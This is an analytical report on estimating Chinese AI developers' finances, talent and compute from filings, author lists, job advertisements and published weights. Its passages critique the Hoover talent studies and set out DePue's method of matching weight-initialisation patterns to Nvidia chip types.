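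MiniMax discloses unusual detail about one supplier, Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba owns about 11% of MiniMax, so Hong Kong's rules on dealings with large shareholders require MiniMax to disclose what it pays that business. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) puts these payments at $3.1 million in 2023, $10.0 million in 2024, $75.9 million in 2025 and $75.6 million in the first half of 2026.

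MiniMax's payments to Alibaba are only part of its computing bill. In the first half of 2026, its research spending minus the pay of all staff was at least $228 million, three times what it paid Alibaba. Most of the rest presumably went to other cloud companies, whose names and prices MiniMax has no similar duty to disclose.

In August 2026 MiniMax asked to raise the ceiling on its payments to Alibaba from $115 million to $300 million for 2026, and from $135 million to $500 million for 2028. The new ceilings needed the approval of independent shareholders, and reporting them as spending or orders would be wrong because they are only upper limits.

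Capital expenditure can be a misleading guide to how much computing power a company uses. Zhipu used more computing power in 2025, but its capital expenditure fell by 84%, from 462.3 million to 74.7 million yuan, because it had moved from leasing equipment, which counts as capital expenditure, to buying computing as a service, which does not.

Net losses are also a poor measure of spending. MiniMax's 2025 annual report shows a pre-tax loss of $1.87 billion, more than seven times its research budget. Much of this was probably an accounting charge on preferred shares, which become a larger liability when a company's value rises. That charge disappeared after the listing. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's loss fell by 11%, but its adjusted loss, which excludes such items, more than doubled to $293 million.

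The written parts of a filing need more scepticism than the accounts. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* counted 96 uses of "MaaS" (model-as-a-service, or access to models over the internet) in Zhipu's prospectus. But in 2024 only 15.5% of Zhipu's revenue came from such services, and most of the rest came from installing models on customers' own machines. The business did later come to match the prospectus's description, with online services making up 86.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

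Zhipu also reports running its models for users on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It made the claim in the management review of its unaudited half-year results, without naming the chips' maker or the hardware it uses for training. The number is plausible for a company with 7.4 million registered users and developers, but it does not show that Zhipu can train a frontier model without Nvidia chips.

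Filings like these exist for only a few developers. Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts for their whole groups, which combine the cost of training a Qwen or Hy model with the costs of much larger businesses. ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek are private. More disclosures may come from Shanghai, where Zhipu planned to raise 15 billion yuan in a second listing and MiniMax was considering one, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

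## Author lists, careers and job advertisements

DeepSeek lists its staff at the end of its main papers, although it publishes no financial accounts. An analyst can use the listed names to work out roughly where the team studied, how fast it is growing and who has left. The procedure has five steps.

1. Copy the names, with any roles and any marks for departed staff. Compare the paper with its web listing, because the two can differ. For example, nine people appear on only one version of DeepSeek's R1 paper.
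2. Find each person in a publication database such as OpenAlex, a free catalogue that gives every author a numbered profile.
3. List the institutions printed on that person's papers, in order of date.
4. Assign each institution to a country, which turns a career into a path such as China → USA → China.
5. Sort the paths into groups, such as "only ever in China", and count them.

The second step includes author disambiguation, where most of the errors start. Disambiguation means deciding which of several people with the same name wrote each publication.

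### The two Hoover studies

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) applied this procedure to five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and January 2025. The papers credit 223 people, 31 of whom worked on all five. Zegart and Johnston call these 31 the Key Team.

The study found OpenAlex profiles for 211 of the authors and affiliations for 201, of whom 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. The study concluded that China can now train world-class AI researchers at home, and that the United States trains others who take their skills back to China.

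In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The seven papers have 356 authors. Johnston and Zegart had affiliation data for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions. Among the internationally mobile researchers, 70.3% had ended up in China.

The domestic share fell by less than two percentage points between the studies, but the share of authors without a known affiliation rose from 10% to 24%, so we can conclude very little from the decline. Tracing people may also get harder, because *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several authors only by initial and surname, such as "B. Li" and "F. Zhou".

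The update also reports a Key Team of 31 people who appear on all seven papers, the same number as before. They can't be the same 31 people, because Fuli Luo, an original member, is missing from the list in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, by Liu, Mei and colleagues (2025). The update puts the Key Team's earlier median at roughly 700 citations, while the 2025 report gave 501. The update also counts ten members with purely Chinese careers, down from 14. The simplest explanation is that the definition of the Key Team changed, so its constant size isn't evidence that nobody left.

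### 98% or 89%

In the full 2025 report, 98% of DeepSeek's authors had at least one past or present Chinese affiliation. A month later, Zegart and Johnston's policy brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base*, gave the figure as 89% without stating the number of people behind it or explaining the difference. The report counts 197 people with a Chinese affiliation, and the two percentages seem to come from dividing that number by different totals.

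| Group used as the total | Size | Share if 197 have a Chinese affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a known affiliation | 201 | 98% |
| Authors with an OpenAlex profile | 211 | 93% |
| Authors in the report's chart of papers per person | 222 | 89% |
| Everyone credited on the five papers | 223 | 88% |

The brief probably used 222, which wrongly treats everyone without a known affiliation as having no tie to China. The ten people with a profile but no affiliation had published very little, and Zegart and Johnston thought they were probably junior staff. Junior staff at a Hangzhou company most likely studied in China.

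Press reports also mix up the totals. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* gave the 197 as out of 211 authors, which would make the share 93%.

The claim that "more than half" never left China depends more on which total is used. It holds for 111 of 201 people, but 111 of 223 is 49.8%. A careful summary would give the count, the total and the number of people missing.

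### People with the same name

Chinese authors are particularly hard to tell apart in publication databases. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 100 most common surnames cover about 87% of the population. International journals also print names in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese, which drops the characters that distinguish them, so 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become "Wang Wei". The 65,241 Chinese physics papers in the study contain 81,177 different names in characters but only 68,601 in pinyin.

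Their software treats two records as one person if they share a co-author, have similar affiliations, cover similar subjects or cite each other. It did almost as well with pinyin as with Chinese characters, though they tested it on only 80 pairs of names. It can wrongly match people on a list like DeepSeek's, because an apparent shared co-author may be two people with the same name, such as Wang Wei.

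OpenAlex can split one person's papers among several profiles or merge several people into one. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked 900 Chinese researchers and found that 87 had more than one profile and 72 had none. They also found merged profiles, including a "Zhang Zhiguo" with three unrelated sets of institutions.

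*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports an extreme case of different people being merged into one profile: OpenAlex credits "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, or one a day for 52 years. The paper argues that such errors hardly affected its results, because only 0.31% of the 111,329 researchers it studied had implausibly strong records. But this check only catches huge mergers, since two or three ordinary careers combined would look like one fairly successful researcher.

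*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports a better result for OpenAlex. A manual check of 100 authors found that 96% of their profiles were correct. Those authors had published at AI conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer participants had Chinese names. The result is reassuring for large international samples, but less so for 223 people, nearly all of whom have Chinese names.

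Zegart and Johnston's tables suggest that OpenAlex merged some DeepSeek authors' records with those of doctors and biologists who have the same names. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, a cancer centre, Boston Children's Hospital and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. A DeepSeek engineer might once have worked at one of these, but probably not so many. The tables also list an average of 61 published works per DeepSeek author, which is a lot for a company that recruits heavily from universities.

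### Checking the careers by hand

Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, used a slower method, searching for the personal websites, LinkedIn pages and other biographies of 31 people whom DeepSeek had listed as core contributors or as departed (not the same 31 as the Key Team). He found education details for 22 and published the individual results in College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, so readers can compare them with Hoover's. The names below are in the order DeepSeek prints them, with the family name last.

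| Person | Foreign ties in the OpenAlex data | Education in the biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Wenfeng Liang, the founder | Repeated moves between China and the US | Two degrees from Zhejiang University |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (US), Microsoft Research (UK) | Sun Yat-sen University, with a joint doctorate at Microsoft Research Asia |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College, classed as having stayed in the US | Tianjin University, doctorate from Peking University |
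| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon (US), Singapore | Doctorate from Peking University |
| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang University, doctorate from Tsinghua |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica (US) | University of Science and Technology of China, doctorate from Tsinghua |

Some of these differences may have innocent explanations. Allen did not count short visits as education, so a doctoral student could have spent a few months at Carnegie Mellon or Michigan. Microsoft Research Asia is based in Beijing, and OpenAlex may have assigned Guo's time there to Microsoft's British laboratory. But the eight years in the United States attributed to Xie probably belong to someone else, especially as Optica is a scientific society for optics.

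The classification of people as "now in the US" looks even weaker. Zegart and Johnston placed 30 of the 201 authors outside China in 2025, including 15 in the United States. Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang had supposedly stayed in the United States, but in December 2025 Liu and colleagues still listed them as DeepSeek staff, without the mark for people who had left. The same list includes Erhang Li and Panpan Huang, two of the four authors who had supposedly never studied or worked in China.

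Merging different people's records can only add institutions to a career, so it makes a team look more international than it is. Missing early careers have the opposite effect, because OpenAlex records an institution only when someone publishes a paper there, and people often complete a master's degree abroad without publishing. For DeepSeek's leading researchers, merging seems to be the bigger problem, judging by their biographies. Among the 22 people whose education he could trace, Allen found only two with degrees from outside China and Hong Kong, one from Australia and one from Texas.

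The main Hoover finding, that DeepSeek's researchers mostly trained in China, therefore still holds and may even be understated. The finding about the United States as a training ground is much less certain because it depends on the 49 people with American affiliations, the group whose records are most likely to include other people's careers.

### Citations

Zegart and Johnston used citation counts to challenge the popular story that DeepSeek's staff were young and inexperienced. DeepSeek's 31 most regular authors, the "Key Team", had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people listed on a report about OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares only DeepSeek's most regular authors with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, below OpenAI's.

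Citations also keep rising after a success. According to the Hoover Institution update, the median citation count for all DeepSeek authors rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, partly because so many researchers cited the company's 2025 papers. Citation counts taken after a breakthrough therefore partly reflect the breakthrough itself, not just the team's earlier experience. An analyst should count only the papers and citations from before each person joined.

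### Wider studies of where researchers go

Everyone in the Hoover samples had worked on a paper for a Chinese company, which people who left China and stayed in America rarely do. The samples therefore can't show how many Chinese researchers return from the United States. If anything, 70.3% is surprisingly low for a company whose jobs are in China, and errors like those above could account for much of the other 29.7%.

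Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, instead followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This is a much better estimate of how many established researchers return, though it excludes people who never went to America.

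The 100 names came from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo built from authors at the same conference. The tracker is now mainly of historical interest. Between the 2019 and 2022 editions, the share of these authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that more of China's talented students are staying home, which fits what Hoover and Allen found at DeepSeek.

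National totals can hide the people who matter most. The return rate was only 10%, but one of the ten who moved to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, another Chinese frontier developer.

### Can talent data give a warning?

Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek "an early-warning indicator". They argue that a country able to staff one frontier developer from its own universities can staff others, and that export controls on chips do nothing about this. They want the United States to compete harder for foreign researchers and improve its own schools. This is persuasive as a warning about China as a whole. More than a dozen Chinese organisations now release strong open models, as we would expect if Zegart and Johnston are right, but confirming their argument would also require career data on those organisations' staff.

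Picking out a particular company in advance is much harder. DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors in January 2024, so an analyst could have followed the same procedure a year before R1. The analyst would probably have found a young team with few citations, drawn from good Chinese universities. Many Chinese AI companies fit that description, and the Hoover studies give no base rate because they do not compare DeepSeek with any of them. Ranking companies by citations would have favoured older laboratories. Other analysts rank whole countries by their share of highly cited papers, which has the same bias towards the past.

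The length of the author list may be more useful than the authors' careers as an indicator, if analysts count the same kinds of staff each time. DeepSeek's first paper did not count 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design as authors, while later papers included such staff. Counting only research and engineering, the list grew from 86 names in January 2024 to 107 that May and 150 in December. By April 2026 it had nearly 300, according to TechNode (2026). A company that doubles its technical staff in 16 months has money and large plans, though some of the new names may be interns.

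Author lists also show departures. In January 2026 the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that all 18 core researchers behind R1 were still at DeepSeek. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) listed one of them, Daya Guo, as an author who had left.

TechNode counted ten such marks on that list, but they cover only people who worked on the model and left before the paper came out. People who left earlier drop off the list without a mark, as Fuli Luo did after R1. Comparing successive lists name by name identifies both groups. The marks aren't always final. DeepSeek listed Ruiqi Ge as departed in the R1 paper but as current staff in December 2025.

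### Job advertisements

Unlike author lists, which name people who have finished a project, job advertisements describe work that a company wants done. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, June 2026) analyzes advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba.

The most useful details in job advertisements concern chips. ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up the software that runs its models, using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. This is strong evidence that ByteDance runs its models on Nvidia chips. In another advertisement, ByteDance preferred applicants with experience of Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese maker, which shows at least an interest in alternatives. Zhipu boasted in an advertisement that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips.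 That model has only 16 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues think Zhipu's largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger.

None of this shows how many chips a company has. Wu and colleagues say their guess is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely train large ones on them. They also looked for signs that developers rent computing power abroad and found none. This is weak evidence against such renting, because a company has little reason to mention it in a job advertisement.

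Job advertisements can reveal construction plans early. In April 2026 DeepSeek advertised several senior data-centre jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, at up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month (CnTechPost, *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch*, 2026). At the end of July, *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company planned a one-gigawatt site there and hoped to have part of it running by late 2027 or early 2028. By August DeepSeek was seeking electrical, cooling and civil engineers for large-scale construction (Ma, *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*).

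The April advertisements therefore gave the place and the general plan more than three months before the size became public. They did not give the size or the type of chip. Xu (2026), who examined why DeepSeek chose Ulanqab, wrote that he had no idea whether the company had smuggled Nvidia's Blackwell chips there.

Advertisements for technical jobs at the Chinese developers required an average of 1.6 years of previous work, compared with 5.5 years at American ones. Part of that gap comes from counting advertisements with no stated requirement as zero years. Among those that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years and the American average was still 5.5. The Chinese companies still seem to hire younger people, which makes citation counts an even poorer way to judge their teams.

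Job advertisements are least informative when every company is hiring for the same work. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (March 2026) reported 17 openings, several of them for work on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help. DeepSeek was working on agents, but so were its competitors. By June, five of the six companies in Epoch's study were advertising jobs working on AI coding or coding agents. MiniMax was the exception, although it had been marketing its M2 model for coding and agents since 2025.

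## Estimating the chips behind a model from its paper and weights

ByteDance's advertisement for a CUDA engineer shows that it uses Nvidia chips, but not how many. A technical paper can help analysts estimate the number if it gives the model's size and the amount of training text. A method that a researcher published in November 2026 can help them identify the type of chip from the model's weights.

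### From a paper to a number of chips

Analysts estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any single token. Many recent models contain a large number of specialised blocks and send each token through only a few of them, so most of their parameters are unused for any given token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Passing a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations.

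DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 contains all the numbers needed for this estimate. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips.

1. The training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. An H800 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 35% of this maximum, or 346 trillion operations a second.
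3. Dividing the compute by this speed gives 9.5 billion chip-seconds, or 2.64 million chip-hours.
4. On 2,048 chips, that would take about 54 days.

DeepSeek disclosed 2.788 million chip-hours, a figure Allen also cited in testimony to Congress. That equals 57 days on 2,048 chips. About 2.66 million of those hours went to the main stage of training, which used the 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 1% too low.

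Some of that accuracy is luck, because the result depends on the assumed 35%. At 25% the estimate would be 3.7 million chip-hours, and at 50% it would be 1.8 million. The result also depends on the number format. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. An analyst who took 35% of that higher maximum speed would have predicted 1.3 million chip-hours. Even with a detailed paper, it's safer to treat such an estimate as right to within a factor of two.

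Using the total number of parameters instead of the active ones is a much worse mistake. For V3, it would make the estimate of training compute 18 times too high.

The calculation can still expose a large understatement. If DeepSeek had disclosed a tenth as many chip-hours, each H800 would have had to perform more than 3,000 trillion operations a second, which is beyond its maximum in either format. But this test relies on DeepSeek's own token count. Outsiders can check the parameter count against the published weights, but they can't check the number of tokens, so a developer that understated its tokens and chip-hours by the same factor would pass the test.

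### One training run and a company's whole stock

The V3 report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which the press usually gave as "under $6 million". DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said the figure excluded its earlier research and trial runs. Buying 2,048 chips at about $30,000 each would have cost roughly $61 million.

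Many people nevertheless took it as the price of catching up with the leading American developers. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3. Shares in several American technology companies fell soon afterwards, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Allen told Congress that commentators were wrong to conclude from DeepSeek's efficiency that developers no longer needed huge numbers of advanced American chips.

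A training run occupies some of a company's chips for a few weeks. The company also needs chips to test ideas, train models it never releases and answer users' questions. V3's training run therefore shows that DeepSeek had access to at least 2,048 H800s, but doesn't show how many more it had. DeepSeek could in principle have finished the same run in 56 hours with 50,000 such chips.

The figure of 50,000 chips comes from two American sources in January 2025. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to American developers, said in a television interview that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, but he gave no evidence. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several Hopper types, including many weaker H20s. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. SemiAnalysis based these estimates on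 its own industry research, most of which outsiders can't check.

Chinese sources account for only part of that money. The Jamestown Foundation, citing High-Flyer's website and social media posts, reports that High-Flyer invested more than 1 billion yuan ($137 million) in two computing clusters, Firefly-1 and Firefly-2, by 2021. It also cites a July 2024 report in a Chinese business newspaper that High-Flyer may have put another 3 billion yuan ($410 million) into DeepSeek at the start. Even if High-Flyer spent all of this on servers, the total would be about a third of the $1.6 billion. High-Flyer may have paid for the rest without announcing it.

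In a September 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s for that model's additional training, at a cost of $294,000. In the supplementary material, it acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and had used them for preparatory work. DeepSeek therefore had more chips than the V3 report alone suggested, but this doesn't confirm either the 50,000 chips or the $1.6 billion. The accounts for its planned Shanghai listing may narrow the range.

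### Few developers name their chips

The V3 report was unusually informative. In June 2026, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues published *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which they believe is the first systematic audit of the hardware used to train open-weight models. They examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, where several of the authors work. For more than 40% of the models, they found no sign of which chips the developer had used.

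Their software searched each model's description page, code repository and any linked paper for terms associated with particular chip makers, such as 昇腾 (Ascend) for Huawei, and passed unclear cases to a language model. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

The 40% figure probably overstates how often developers disclose their training hardware. The software counts a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips, but many developers mention CUDA only in their instructions for running the finished model. On the other hand, Ríos and colleagues note that some details appear only in Chinese-language announcements, which the software did not search. The 4,000 models also include many small ones, so the figure is not an estimate for frontier developers.

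Zhipu was the only notable developer that mentioned training on Huawei's Ascend chips in its own documents. Ríos and colleagues cite press reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek does not mention training on Huawei chips in its model pages or technical reports.

Closed models are no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of them, and some of that information comes from sources other than the developers.

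### How a chip leaves a trace in the weights

On 12 November 2026, researcher Will DePue published a way to get some of this information without the developer's help. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* concludes from published weights that four Chinese developers started their newest models on Blackwell chips.

Before training, the software sets each weight to a number that looks random but comes from a fixed formula. The formula turns a single number, the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed and settings always produce the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

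A chip fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the work among threads that run in parallel. Each thread has its own list of numbers, determined by the seed, and the threads take turns along the row of weights. On an imaginary chip with four threads, thread 1 fills weights 1, 5 and 9, so weight 5 gets thread 1's second number. With five threads, thread 1 fills weights 1, 6 and 11, and weight 5 gets thread 5's first number. The layout of the starting weights therefore depends on the number of threads.

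Owen (2026) reports in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that PyTorch, the widely used AI software that DePue examined, runs 2,048 threads on each of the chip's processor cores when there are enough weights to fill. Nvidia calls these cores streaming multiprocessors.

| Chips | Generation | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
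| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

The method cannot distinguish between chips with the same number of cores, so a Hopper match could mean an H100 or the weaker H800 made for China.

Training changes most of the weights but leaves some almost untouched. For instance, developers often reserve places in a model's vocabulary for tokens that never occur in the training text, and the weights for those tokens keep nearly their original values. The other weights keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values, which can be measured across billions of weights.

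Other research supports the idea that traces of the starting weights survive training. *SeedPrints* (2025) found that a language model's starting weights bias it toward certain tokens before any training, and that these biases remain detectable throughout training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) used a method also called SeedPrints to distinguish models that differed only in their random starting weights, even after extensive training. The two papers appear to come from the same line of work, so they are not fully independent, and identifying chips was not the goal of either.

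### The search and the strength of the matches

DePue did not know the seeds, so his software tried about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout and picked the one that best reproduced the traces in a model's weights. He then tested that combination, unchanged, on other weights from the same model that he had kept out of the search.

A search this large will produce some strong matches by chance. DePue measures a match's strength in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds ordinary random variation. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before they announce a discovery, but six trillion tries would produce more than a million matches of that strength by chance. Unemployment Labs expects the strongest chance match to reach about 8 sigma. Its best evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test it reports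 is at 20 sigma, so chance can't explain these results.

A match could still be wrong for other reasons, such as a mistaken assumption about how the software assigns threads. DePue therefore applied the method to 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the results agreed every time. This is reassuring, though a method that was wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. The most relevant case may be Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia names the GB200 for one phase of its training, and the model matches 152 cores, the number expected for that chip.

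DePue also tested two of the matches on actual chips. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 full rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights bit for bit, while a Hopper H100 did not. DePue also rented a GB200 and reproduced the pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The table lists the six models that match Blackwell, with Unemployment Labs' estimates of the chips needed to train them.

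| Developer | Last Hopper match before the change | Blackwell match | Cores | Chips for the run, best estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | 148 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 152 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 152 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
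| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 152 | No separate estimate |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 148 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 152 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with further training, so the six matches may represent only five separate starts. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, matches Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. This is consistent with Moonshot adding a new component to an older model just as it was getting access to newer chips.

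The finding is more convincing because the method does not match every model to Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, another Chinese start-up, all match Hopper. Zhipu did not name its training hardware in its half-year results, so this match helps fill that gap. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model's weights.

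Outsiders cannot apply the method to closed models such as Qwen4-Max and ByteDance's strongest Doubao models. A developer may therefore appear in the table only because it publishes its weights, and ByteDance's absence is not evidence about its chips.

### What a match leaves open

A match identifies the chip that created the starting weights. DeepSeek could have created them on one machine and done most of the training on others, including Huawei's, so the finding doesn't contradict reports that V4 was trained on a mix of chips. But the program that trains a large model usually creates the starting weights on the same chips it trains on, so it's a reasonable guess that Blackwell chips did at least part of the training. Unemployment Labs also treats this as an inference.

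The chip estimates depend on that inference. DePue used the 6 × parameters × tokens rule and assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their maximum speed and that a run lasted two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. For DeepSeek-V3, the same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the disclosed 2,048. But that match on one well-documented run does little to support estimates for models whose run length is a guess, and Owen notes that Unemployment Labs expresses little confidence in its numbers for the newer models.

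Its cost estimates are even weaker. Unemployment Labs assumed about $70,000 per chip, based on a press report about a purchase for ByteDance in Malaysia, and concluded that the five clusters would cost more than half a billion dollars in total. The full ranges in the table give a total between about $180 million and $1.9 billion. If the developers rented the chips for a few months, they paid only a fraction of the purchase price. Unemployment Labs also suggests that the developers have probably spent billions on restricted chips in all, but five training runs are not enough evidence for this, just as V3's run was not enough to estimate DeepSeek's chip stock in 2024.

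Chips from another maker are also a possible explanation. Owen describes how DePue configured an AMD MI300X to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units and found that it produced the same layouts as the Blackwell chips. The full MI300X has 304 units, so a developer would have had to switch off about half of every chip, which few would have a reason to do.

DePue tested this possibility by looking at rounding, because Nvidia and AMD chips sometimes round the result of the same calculation differently. In V4-Flash, he found 377 surviving values for which the two makers' chips would give different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia, none matched AMD, and 14 matched neither. That rules out AMD for V4-Flash. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, so AMD remains possible for them, though unlikely. The MI300X also needs a licence for export to China, so an AMD match would raise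 much the same questions about access to restricted hardware.

The weights cannot show where the chips were or who owned them. Unemployment Labs notes that nobody has reported an export licence for Blackwell chips to China, but a developer could have rented them in another country without importing anything. Finding out whether anyone broke the law would take other evidence, such as an invoice, a shipping record or a rental contract.

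DePue has published code and selected weights for five models so that readers can rerun the comparisons. Jones points out that this is not an independent replication, and his outlet did not attempt one. By early December 2026, no other team appeared to have published one, and the four developers did not appear to have responded publicly.

To replicate the finding properly, a team would start from the developers' original files, repeat the search with separately written code and test the result on rented Hopper and Blackwell chips. The team would need to know the exact software version and settings because, according to PyTorch's documentation, the same seed can give different results on different versions or hardware. Checking a single match should take little compute, since the seed and layout are already known. The developers can't prevent a replication, because many people already have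 copies of the weights.

### Official claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot

Months before DePue published his report, American officials had accused two of the four developers of using Blackwell chips. In February 2026 an unnamed senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on them (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official thought the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, but declined to say how the government got this information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy criticised American export controls in general without addressing the accusation.

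In December 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that the claim "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not comment.

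DePue's results support the claims about the type of chip. Both V4 models match Blackwell, and his evidence comes from the weights, not from the government's sources. The results do not support the claims about smuggling or Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek's advertisements for data-centre staff in that region don't settle the matter either, since they were for a site it was still planning.

The two V4 models also match different Blackwell layouts, so DeepSeek seems to have had access to at least two kinds of system. The systems could have been in the same data centre, but they could just as well have been in different places or had different owners.

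The official also told Reuters that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing the model. If DeepSeek tried, it missed the starting weights. Now that the method is public, a developer that wants to hide its use of Blackwell chips can create its starting weights on another kind of machine. The lack of a Blackwell match will therefore be weaker evidence that a developer didn't use those chips for future models than for older ones.

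In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Kratsios considered this a breach of the export rules and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Kratsios published no documents with the post, so readers could not check the claim at the time.

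In July, Chinese companies could not legally buy Blackwell chips but could apparently still rent them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The two halves of Kratsios's sentence therefore describe different conduct, and DePue's method cannot show which happened.

The article also cites a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot used the data centres of two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough Blackwell chips for the whole run, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers across more than one site.

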